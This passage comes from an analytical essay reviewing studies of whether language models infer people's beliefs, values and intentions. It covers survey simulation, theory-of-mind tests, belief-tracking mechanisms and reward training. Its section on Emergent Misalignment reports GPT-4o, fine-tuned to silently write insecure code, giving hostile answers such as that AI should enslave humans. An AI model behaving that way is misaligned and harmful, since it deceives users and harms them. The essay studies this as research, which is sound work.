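Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the expected-value rule, while people's actual choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to what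 people had chosen.

In a second experiment, models ranked choices, such as someone taking one sweet over two others, by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 choices had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so GPT-4o seems to have learned people's beliefs about how others choose more than how people actually choose.

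We would expect this result if the reflection view were right. Psychologists have been writing about how people depart from expected value since the 1970s, so GPT-4o could surely have described these departures if asked, much as other models could state Newton's law without applying it to a planet. But the written reasoning may explain part of the result. When GPT-4-Turbo answered without it, the correlation of its predictions with expected value fell from 0.93 to 0.41, while their correlation with people's real choices hardly changed. A model told to reason about numbers may just do a calculation and report the answer as its prediction. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so they can't say whether people would have done better.

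These models date from 2024. Bini and Jin (2026) found that more advanced models respond more like humans in tasks about preferences, though the most advanced often respond rationally in tasks about beliefs. The study measured the models' own responses to experiments designed for people, so it doesn't establish whether the gap that Liu and colleagues found in predicting people has closed.

### Getting from belief to action

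A model could represent people's beliefs correctly and still mispredict their behavior. *Bias Cascade* (2026) gives an example in which people and a model assign the same probability to cooperation being worthwhile, 1/4 without an intervention and 3/4 with it. People cooperate only when they believe it is worthwhile, so the intervention raises cooperation by 50 percentage points. Preference training has made the model agreeable, so it always cooperates, and the intervention has no effect in its simulation.

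Models can also overstate how closely real people's beliefs and actions are related. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. They gave three small models each participant's profile and had them predict the person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and score on a measure of environmental action. Belief and action correlated at 0.11 among the real participants and at 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. The simulated correlation rose to 0.75 when they prompted the model to reason from values and beliefs to behaviour.

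So the model predicted that people who say they care about the climate will act accordingly, apparently inferring their behaviour from their stated views. Yet the prompt with the correlation of 0.75 also gave the most accurate treatment effects overall, so the exaggerated link between views and behaviour can't explain all of the model's errors. Telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes sometimes improved its predictions and sometimes made them worse.

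The researchers came close to the test of changing the evidence by rewriting messages to argue the opposite. GPT-4o-mini's predictions about belief and policy support generally shifted as they should, but its predictions about action showed no consistent pattern. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) found something similar when models simulated who falls for misinformation. The models gave too much weight to people's attitudes and behaviour and largely ignored their personal networks.

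People can also misjudge how much others support something, so perceived support can differ from actual support. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* covered 125 countries. When the researchers added each country's average willingness to contribute, Claude and Llama got better at predicting how much support people there perceived. GPT and Gemini got worse because they relied too heavily on the new figure, partly confusing what people were willing to do with what people thought others were willing to do.

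### Simulated respondents and digital twins

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey questions as a person with a given profile, such as a 60-year-old Portuguese nurse. A digital twin is a simulated respondent based on detailed information about one real person. Researchers often judge simulated respondents by whether the average and spread of their answers match those in human polls, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) documents. A match shows that the model can reproduce a group's answers, but it may still predict individuals' answers poorly.

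Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini the profiles of 14,000 real people from a European survey, including their values, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with those people's own. They think of a person's answer as having two parts:

answer = typical answer for the profile + individual part

The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with an estimate of the typical answer, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answers.

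The low figures look worse than they are, because people with the same profile disagree a good deal and nobody could infer those differences from the profile. Even the estimate of the typical answer had a correlation of only 0.44 with what individuals said. A model whose answers correlate with that estimate at 0.59, and which has no information about how individuals differ from it, should correlate with individuals' answers at about 0.59 × 0.44, or 0.26. The results are close to this, so the models behaved much like someone who knows the type of person and nothing else.

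The models' answers can be criticized for being too consistent. Profiles accounted for about 19% of the variation in people's answers but about 70% of the variation in the models'. If 60% of people with some profile vote, a 60% chance of voting is the right prediction for each of them, but a simulated group of 1,000 should contain 400 non-voters. A model that gives everyone the most likely answer would produce none. Running the models again added little variety.

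Digital twins are a better test because they are built from far more evidence about the individual. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, preferences and habits of judgement. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article. The table compares the twins with models that had less information.

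| Information in the prompt | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, so an accuracy of around 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. The correlation shows that the twins got some information about individuals from the extra answers, but not much. It doesn't show how much information was there to get, since even an ideal predictor might struggle to guess from a personality test whether someone will share an article.

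An earlier study reported much better results for twins built from two-hour interviews, including a far higher correlation. But Peng and colleagues point out that the earlier study calculated the correlation across questions for each person, while they calculated it across people for each question. A model that predicts that everyone likes holidays and dislikes taxes will get a high correlation across questions for almost anyone, even with no information about that person.

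Later work on individuals has mostly found similar results. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested personas of Dutch panel members against answers those members gave after the model's training cutoff. The personas improved the match with the overall distribution of answers, especially on topics related to stable traits and values, but were of limited use for predicting individuals. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models on Americans' policy opinions and found that the models relied heavily on party and did much worse on less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Reordering the same facts about people could change the estimated level of public support by more than ten percentage points.

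Predicting a Republican's views from their party is inference, since nobody has written down what that particular person thinks. But it is crude because it uses only one piece of the evidence. A model that weighed all the evidence also wouldn't give a different answer just because the person's age was listed before their income.

### Asking a model what people value

"What do people value?" could refer to what people say they value, what they choose, or what they would still endorse after thinking it over. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which often reflect ideals or what sounds good, from revealed preferences, which show up in choices (*Alignment Revisited*, 2025). A model that answers from what people have written about their values will mostly report stated preferences, unless it corrects for how people behave.

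How much this matters probably depends on the topic. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their choices in 13 new pairs with 74% accuracy when given their earlier choices and 71% when given their instructions. Two earlier choices were as informative as the instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote in people's place worked about as well as the choices, so these preferences can be put into words, but people have trouble doing it.

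The three-point difference is small, but people have little reason to misrepresent how they feel about lotteries. The difference is likely to be larger for charity, prejudice or voting, where some answers sound much better than others.

Inferring people's values from their choices alone would also be a mistake. Someone who stayed home on election day may value voting but have been ill. And if the 300 people who falsely say they voted are lying, they presumably expect others to approve of voting, so their lies are evidence of what the town admires. A model that corrects 90% to 60% and discards the difference will be right about turnout but will lose some of the best evidence of what people there value.

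## Whether models infer what a particular writer or character believes, wants or is like

A model can predict how a town will vote without representing what any one voter thinks. Working out what a particular person believes or wants is harder, especially when the text doesn't state it. Researchers have tested what models can infer about characters in stories, the writers of real posts, and hidden facts behind a set of training documents.

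### Characters who are wrong

Since the 1980s, psychologists have given children false-belief tasks, in which a character is wrong about something the child knows. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who keeps track only of the marble expects Sally to look for it in the box when she returns. To predict that she'll look in the basket, the child has to keep track of what Sally saw. Psychologists call the ability to work out other people's mental states theory of mind.

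Kosinski gave 11 models 40 false-belief tasks, which a research assistant wrote from scratch so that the models couldn't have memorized them. A model got credit for a task only if it answered eight versions correctly, including some in which the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave a wider set of tests to several models and, as IEEE Spectrum reported, to 1,907 people. Both the models and the people got nearly all the false-belief questions right.

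Kosinski's stories were new but followed familiar plots. The Sally-Anne story appears in many textbooks, from which a model could learn that whoever leaves the room will look for an object where they left it. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested this by making small changes that should reverse the answer. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99% probability to her believing it held chocolate. The probability was still 95% when Ullman made the bag transparent, and 98% when he said that Sam couldn't read.

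Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average score. If a machine gets a hundred problems like 3 × 7 right and then completely fails at 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply.

Newer models may have trained on Ullman's paper, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories with the same kinds of change for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief in Ullman's stories, and newer models' scores on the new stories, where a score of 1 is perfect.

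| Change to the story | GPT-3.5, wrong belief | Claude without reasoning | Claude with reasoning | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 95% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The character can't read the label | 98% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 97% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The character packed and labelled it | 87% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Someone moves an object between transparent containers | 94% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
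| Someone moves an object from the top of one container to the top of another | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The person moving the object phones to say so | 97% | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

The newer models did much better, but mostly failed on two of the changes. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view when Adu comes back, yet Claude predicted he would look on the chest. The summary of its reasoning described the story as a "classic false belief task", which suggests the familiar plot determined the answer.

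De Haan and colleagues think instead that models fail here because they can't picture the room. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reported a similar failure in earlier models, which often missed that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. But Claude did handle a single transparent container. Ullman's version of that story says outright that one can see inside, while his story with two containers mentions only glass and transparent plastic. So models may take account of what a character sees only when the text points it out. The question is also a little unfair, since a person might head for the chest before noticing the flower.

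Most of these models have had extensive post-training, so their success doesn't show that predicting text is enough. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models, including many base models, on 192 passages. A passage might end with "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the old and new locations:

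log odds = log P(old location) − log P(new location)

The log odds should be higher when John missed the move, but they were reliably higher in only 14 of the models. The best models got 74.5% of the passages right, compared with 82.7% for people. One of these was a base model, OLMo 2 13B, so next-token prediction can teach a network to track, to some extent, what a character knows.

Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the old location after "John thinks" than after "John looks in". Writers often use "thinks" when somebody may be wrong, so a model could learn this tendency from wording alone. Wording could also explain the tendency in people, since it was no stronger in them than in many models. But people were more sensitive than any of the models to whether John had seen the move.

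The leading models have since improved. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 estimated the probability that a character would look for an object in each of several containers. People who know where the object really is tend to overestimate the chance that the character will look there. GPT-5 didn't show this bias and gave a probability of about 100% to the container that fitted the character's belief. It was right about the belief but probably too confident about the behaviour, since people sometimes look, for no good reason, somewhere other than where they think an object is.

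### Using a belief to predict what someone will do

Models can identify a character's belief and then fail to use it when predicting what the character will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with short stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould and, separately, whether she will pay for the can or report it.

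*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on these questions. The model got 99.4% of the questions about mental states right but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Random guessing between two options would score 50%, so the model must have been making a consistent mistake, probably predicting what someone who knew about the mould would do.

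Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%, so it could use the belief when the prompt drew attention to it. Worked examples raised the score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered the score on judging whether a character had acted reasonably, from 26.2% to 14.0%. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, argue that standard tests miss this kind of problem because they don't check for a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour.

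In a game, a model has to act on its predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. To do well over 150 rounds, a model had to anticipate how the employer would react to its earlier choices. Models also played a version of rock-paper-scissors, with letters instead of the usual names, against opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adapted to these opponents and did better than the human participants.

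GPT-5 must have inferred something, because a model can't retrieve an opponent's next move. But the opponents were computer programs following fixed rules, and a model may be able to find the pattern in their moves without representing anyone's beliefs. Higher scores also don't always reflect accurate predictions. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's choice before each move, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were worse than chance.

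### How a model keeps track of who knows what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how some models answer questions about characters' beliefs. In their stories, two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct most closely and found that it works in four steps:

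1. It labels each person, container and drink as first or second in the story. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. Prakash and colleagues call these labels ordering IDs.
2. At the token for each drink, it stores the labels of the person and container that go with it. The token "coffee" now carries "second person, second container, second drink".
3. When a question asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the model brings the labels for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt. It looks back for the drink with matching labels and retrieves only the label "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
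4. It looks back again, this time for the word with the label "second drink", and retrieves "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

The method suits a network trained to predict text. The model processes the story before the question appears, so it stores information where it can retrieve it later.

To test the last step, the researchers wrote a second story with Carla first and different drinks, in which the right answer was "tea". They copied the activations at the last token from this story into the original. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the model had already retrieved the word by then. Copying them anywhere between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which wasn't the right answer to either story. This was because the model had copied the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. The result was consistent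 across 80 pairs of stories and is very hard to explain unless the model uses such a label.

The researchers then tested the labels at the drinks. They swapped the story's two sentences, so that the beer came second, and copied each drink's activations from this version onto the same word in the original. At layers 33 to 38, this made the model answer "beer" for Carla's cup. The original story's words hadn't changed, but the beer now carried the labels that the model used to find the answer. Changing the labels at the names and containers between layers 20 and 34 had the same effect, provided they kept the drinks' activations fixed.

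So far, the model only needs to know which drink goes with which person and container, and it could use much the same lookup to say what is really in the cup. Beliefs matter more when the question is what Bob thinks is in Carla's cup. The model should answer "coffee" if the story says Bob can see Carla, and "unknown", as the prompt instructs, if he can't.

When a story says who can see whom, the model creates another label at that sentence and later uses it to look up what Bob saw. Prakash and colleagues call this the visibility lookback. They copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't. Replacing the activations at the visibility sentence made the model name a drink, but only at layers 10 to 23. Replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to replace both, because the label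 at the sentence has to match the copy used to find it. The retrieved information seems to identify the person Bob observed, though the evidence for that is preliminary.

These experiments meet the use condition, and the model can't have retrieved the answers from its corpus, because the pairings of people and drinks are arbitrary. The experiments show that a model can keep Bob's knowledge separate from the facts of the story. But the story states who can see whom, so the model never has to work out that Bob would notice something, which is the step Claude seems to have missed with the flower. Also, all the models were post-trained, and the researchers analysed only stories that the models got right.

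### The writer of a passage

The writer of an ordinary online comment may reveal much less on purpose than a story usually reveals about its characters. *Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy Via Inference with Large Language Models* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could infer attributes such as a writer's age, location and occupation from Reddit posts. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

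One example from Staab and colleagues is a comment about getting stuck waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Drivers in Melbourne make hook turns, which cross traffic from the far lane and are rare in most other places, so the writer probably lives there. The model can retrieve the fact about Melbourne, since many people have written about its roads, but it has to infer where this writer lives. Staab and colleagues also found that anonymizing the text didn't prevent such inferences, as we would expect when the clues are details that people don't think of as personal.

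The 85% score partly measures agreement with other readers, because people labelled the profiles by reading them. For an attribute such as sex, always guessing the more common answer would also score fairly well. A writer's age or city is much easier to infer than an intention, because it leaves many traces and has a definite answer.

Identifying a writer by name can require even less knowledge of the person. In the 1960s, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used word frequencies to determine who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers. Alexander Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while James Madison used it about 0.2 times. A 2,000-word essay by Hamilton should therefore contain six uses on average, and one by Madison 0.4. If uses occur independently, the chance that an essay contains none is

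P(none | Hamilton) = e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025

P(none | Madison) = e⁻⁰·⁴ ≈ 0.67

An essay without "upon" is about 270 times as likely if Madison wrote it. This is good evidence about who wrote the essay, but it is no evidence about what he wanted from a constitution.

A language model might identify the writer of an unpublished essay by matching its habits of wording to other essays by the same person in its corpus. Researchers can disrupt this by paraphrasing the essay or translating it into another language. If the model still identifies the writer, it must be using something else, such as favourite topics or arguments. Even then, it could be matching these to opinions the writer has already published.

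A better test of whether a model can infer what a writer is like is to have it predict something that neither the essay nor the writer's published work reveals, such as their view on an unrelated question, and check the answer with the writer. Digital twins did poorly on a similar test, so a model could be very good at recognizing a writer and still predict poorly how that writer will respond to something new.

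### When people don't say what they mean

To understand irony or a hint, a reader has to work out what someone means when it differs from the literal meaning of their words. Bender and Koller define understanding as working out what someone means from their words, so these tests are directly relevant to their argument.

GPT-4 outperformed people at recognizing irony in Strachan and colleagues' tests, according to the review *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*. It had trouble with faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realizing it. Llama 2 did at least as well as people on these, but probably not because it understood the speakers better. The speaker in a faux pas never knows that the remark will hurt, so a model that always answers that the speaker didn't know will be right every time. Strachan and colleagues found signs that Llama 2 had this bias when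 they varied the stories. GPT-4's errors seemed to come from avoiding committing to an answer, even when it could identify the more likely one.

De Haan and colleagues gave newer models stories containing lies, white lies, jokes, sarcasm and double bluffs. GPT-5 interpreted and explained all of them correctly. In one story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a packet of flour bursts everywhere. His father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude raised the possibility of sarcasm but concluded that the father had seen only the clean part of the room. That reading is possible, but most people would expect him to have noticed the flour.

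The stories came from earlier research, so the models' training data may include them or similar ones. Sarcastic praise after a disaster is also common enough that a model could recognize it without working out what this particular father wants. A stronger test would change only the evidence about the speaker, for example by making the father blind, so that his remark about the kitchen is probably sincere.

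Subbiah and colleagues' unpublished stories avoid the problem of familiarity. They are also closer to the Dickens case, because the question is what an actual writer meant. But even a writer's approval of a summary doesn't show that it captures what they meant, because writers can be pleased by a reading they hadn't thought of.

### A fact that no document states

A model can also learn about someone or something from many separate documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact during training if no single document revealed it. They invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities, then trained GPT-3.5 further on statements about how far each one was from other places. A typical statement was that City 50337 is about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

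A city's distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance picks out one of them. City 50337 was Paris, but no document included that fact. The researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of Paris so that the model couldn't copy a near neighbour, and added noise so that the distances wouldn't match ones it had memorized.

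When the researchers then asked for the name of each hidden city, the models gave the right one 56% of the time. The models also assigned 57% of the probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The prompts contained none of the distances, and the models didn't write out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the training documents in a prompt, so it probably inferred the cities during training.

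Other tasks required combining far more evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers trained each model on single flips of one coin. The probabilities the models later gave identified the right coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4. But the results depended heavily on the prompt, and the models did poorly when the training documents contained no name, such as "City 50337", to attach the hidden fact to.

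This is good evidence that a model can infer the source behind its training data, not just repeat what the documents state. But the hidden facts were much simpler than a person's mind, and each experiment used thousands of documents about little else. Evidence of what Dickens wanted is also scattered, across novels, letters and his friends' recollections. Nobody knows whether a model would combine it in the same way, especially when so much of the text about Dickens already contains other people's interpretations of him.

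### Training on insecure code

Sometimes a model seems to infer something about its training data that nobody intended to teach. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. When they then asked it a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model didn't do this.

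No example in the new training data mentions enslaving people. The model could have learned to write about it from science fiction in its pre-training data, but it still had to connect that kind of writing with insecure code. One explanation is that it inferred what kind of character would write such code. This extends Andreas's idea that models represent the writers of their training text.

The reviewer calculation shows how the inference might work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the assistant is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant hides a flaw in 95% of its answers, while a well-meaning one leaves an unmentioned flaw in 5%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 19, and after only three of them the odds are

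19³ / 1,000 ≈ 6.9

or about 7 to 1 that the assistant is malicious.

A comparison by Betley and colleagues fits this explanation. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users said they needed it for a computer security class. A well-meaning assistant would write insecure code for such a class, so the code is no longer a sign of malice. Models trained on this version showed almost none of the harmful behaviour elsewhere.

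OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that became more active in models with emergent misalignment. In ordinary text, quotations from morally questionable characters activated the same feature. Strengthening it made a model's answers more harmful, and suppressing it made them less so. This supports the idea that the model had learned about a type of character, though the researchers chose the description "persona" after looking at what activated the feature.

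A simpler explanation is that networks represent many kinds of harmful output in a similar way. Training on insecure code could then increase harmful output in general, without any inference about who wrote the code. This also fits the comparison with the security class, since insecure code isn't harmful when a student asks for it. A third possibility is that the new training weakens the effects of earlier safety training. This fits that comparison less well, because both sets of training data contained equally insecure code.

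*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could help predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. The training also changed activations in fairly similar ways on the training prompts and on unrelated questions. Both results suggest that the training draws on something already in the model, but they don't show whether that is a type of character or a general tendency towards harm.

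If the model inferred a character, there must also be a reason why its answers were harmful only some of the time. By the calculation above, 6,000 examples should have left the model almost certain that the code's author was malicious. But the code might suggest carelessness instead, and even malicious people don't show malice in every answer. Researchers could test whether the model infers a character by training it on the same flawed code in a context that presents the author as an incompetent beginner. If the model infers a character, it should become careless elsewhere, for example by making mistakes in recipes. If the training only increases harmful output, the model should become hostile anyway.

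### Whether inferring an intention requires having one

On the simulator account, a network can represent a character's aims without sharing them. The same goes for beliefs. A model can represent that Carla's cup holds coffee and also that Bob doesn't know what is in it. If representing Bob's ignorance meant sharing it, the model would both know and not know what was in the cup.

Some philosophers think that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation and seeing what they would decide. If so, a detective who works out that someone is planning a burglary must be able to form intentions herself, though she needn't intend to steal. Even if this is true of people, it may not be true of every system that predicts them. The model in Prakash and colleagues' experiments found Bob's belief by looking up labels, which didn't require it to decide what it would do in Bob's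 place.

Whether a model has intentions of its own is a separate question. Millière and Buckner discuss the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help achieve a goal over several steps. Some systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. Butlin thinks desires require more, including a coherent set of goals that the system has learned and uses in practical reasoning. A model that met neither standard could still correctly infer that Dickens wanted to please Bulwer-Lytton.

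The distinction between representing a character's intentions and having them is less clear when an inferred character affects everything a model writes. If GPT-4o did infer a malicious assistant from insecure code, it then wrote as that assistant without being asked to play a part. Representing hostility to predict a villain's next line is different from letting it shape advice to a real user. The model still may not intend harm, but a user who follows its advice is harmed just as much whether or not it does.

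## What training on feedback and rewards adds to imitating text

When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, they gave it more text to imitate. In much of the post-training behind current assistants, the model instead writes its own answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from outside the model's corpus, contrary to the reflection view's assumption that the corpus is the source of everything in the model.

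### Scoring answers instead of matching them

Suppose a textbook proves a theorem in two pages, and a one-line proof also exists. In next-token prediction, the loss penalizes a model for any probability it gives to the one-line proof, because the textbook's author wrote something else. A reward for correct proofs treats the two as equally good. Training on such a reward aims to maximize

J = Σ P(y | x) R(y)

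Here x is the problem, and the sum runs over every answer y the model might write. R(y) is 1 if a proof checker accepts the answer or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise, and no term in the formula measures how closely the answer resembles human writing.

In one common method, the model attempts a problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If right attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, and two out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Because the score depends only on correctness, a wrong proof written in a professor's style gets the same weight as gibberish.

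The steps a model writes out before its answer needn't look like good human reasoning either. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of these steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right. Some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps.

Rewarding a model for working code also gives it evidence about what programs do, because the reward depends on running its code. The model in Bender and Koller's Java thought experiment saw programs but never ran one, so their argument about learning from form alone doesn't apply to a model trained this way.

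Training on human preferences differs less clearly from imitating human text, because people still judge the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used people's example answers and rankings to turn GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. In tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model can hardly have stored more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, so the training must have mostly changed how it used the knowledge it had.

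The reflection view seems able to account for training on preferences, since rankings can be treated as more human judgement added to the corpus. Farrell and colleagues already count the raters among the people whose knowledge a chatbot passes on. The same argument doesn't work for a proof checker. People wrote the checker's rules, but those rules don't include a method for finding proofs, just as the rules of Othello don't include a strategy for winning.

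### What an activation is for

Some philosophers think this training also affects what a model's activations are about. Millière and Buckner use a frog to illustrate the underlying problem. A signal in the frog's brain occurs when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. If the signal stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. A common solution is that the signal stands for flies because evolution selected it for detecting them, so responding to a bee is a mistake.

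In a language model, training takes the place of evolution. Next-token prediction selects internal states that help to predict text, so their function seems to concern only text. Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training on human preferences can give these states a further function. Raters prefer factually accurate answers, so this training selects states partly because they help the model describe the world accurately. A state that carries information about Paris could in this way acquire the function of representing the city itself. The corpus already connects that state to the real Paris, because the city influenced what people wrote about it. On this argument, representing the world depends on whether training selected states for doing so, and a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient.

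The frog's problem also arises with raters, though. A rater who believes a popular myth will reward a model for repeating it, so the training may select states for tracking what raters think is true. Researchers have also had trouble finding a general representation of truth inside models. Millière and Buckner describe experiments by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

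Mollo and Millière may also understate what pre-training can do. Othello-GPT's representation of the board survived training because tracking the board helped the network predict legal moves. If that is enough to give the representation a function, next-token prediction can produce representations of the world without feedback from raters.

A function of this kind depends on history. Two networks with identical weights would write identical text, but if they had reached those weights through different training, one might represent Paris while the other didn't. The argument is therefore about what a model's states mean, and it doesn't settle whether feedback gives the model new abilities.

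### Whether rewards add new abilities

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on checkable rewards. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

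Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B. The table gives invented figures for a base model and for the same model after reward training.

| | Solves A in one try | Solves B in one try | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one try, the reward-trained model looks almost three times as good as the base model. With 256 tries, the base model nearly always solves both problems, while the trained model still can't solve B. Training has made it reliable at A, but it can no longer solve B even rarely, as the base model does on a single try.

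Yue and colleagues found this crossover in several families of models, on tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The reward-trained models did better at k = 1, but their base models did better when k was large. The base models could already produce the kinds of solution that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base models and can't exceed theirs. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. Since distillation is a form of imitation, these results count against the view that imitation is the shallow part of training.

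A high pass@k can overstate a base model's ability. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses will include the right one about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain the coding results, because a random program almost never passes its tests.

Saying that a solution was "already" in the base model can also mislead, because a model gives some probability to practically any string and would write any proof given enough attempts. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will write the whole proof about once in a quadrillion attempts. If training on rewards raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Although this could be called making an existing solution more likely, the base model couldn't have solved the problem in any useful sense.

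*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues against Yue and colleagues that reward training can take a model beyond its base if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Rewards can't directly teach a model to solve problems it never solves, because it has no successes to learn from. But the same base model would solve a five-step problem once in 32 attempts, which is often enough to learn from, and could then use what it learned on longer problems. Yue and colleagues' finding probably describes reward training in early 2025 rather than a limit on what rewards can do.

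Even if their finding is correct, it doesn't help the reflection view much. If a base model can solve an unfamiliar problem within 256 tries, it learned how by predicting text, as the process view predicts. If it can't, and the trained model can, the ability didn't come from the corpus alone. A defender of the reflection view can avoid both conclusions only by arguing that the solutions were close enough to published ones for the base model to retrieve them. That is possible for school mathematics, but much harder to believe about the results of 2026.

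### Theorems that no corpus contained

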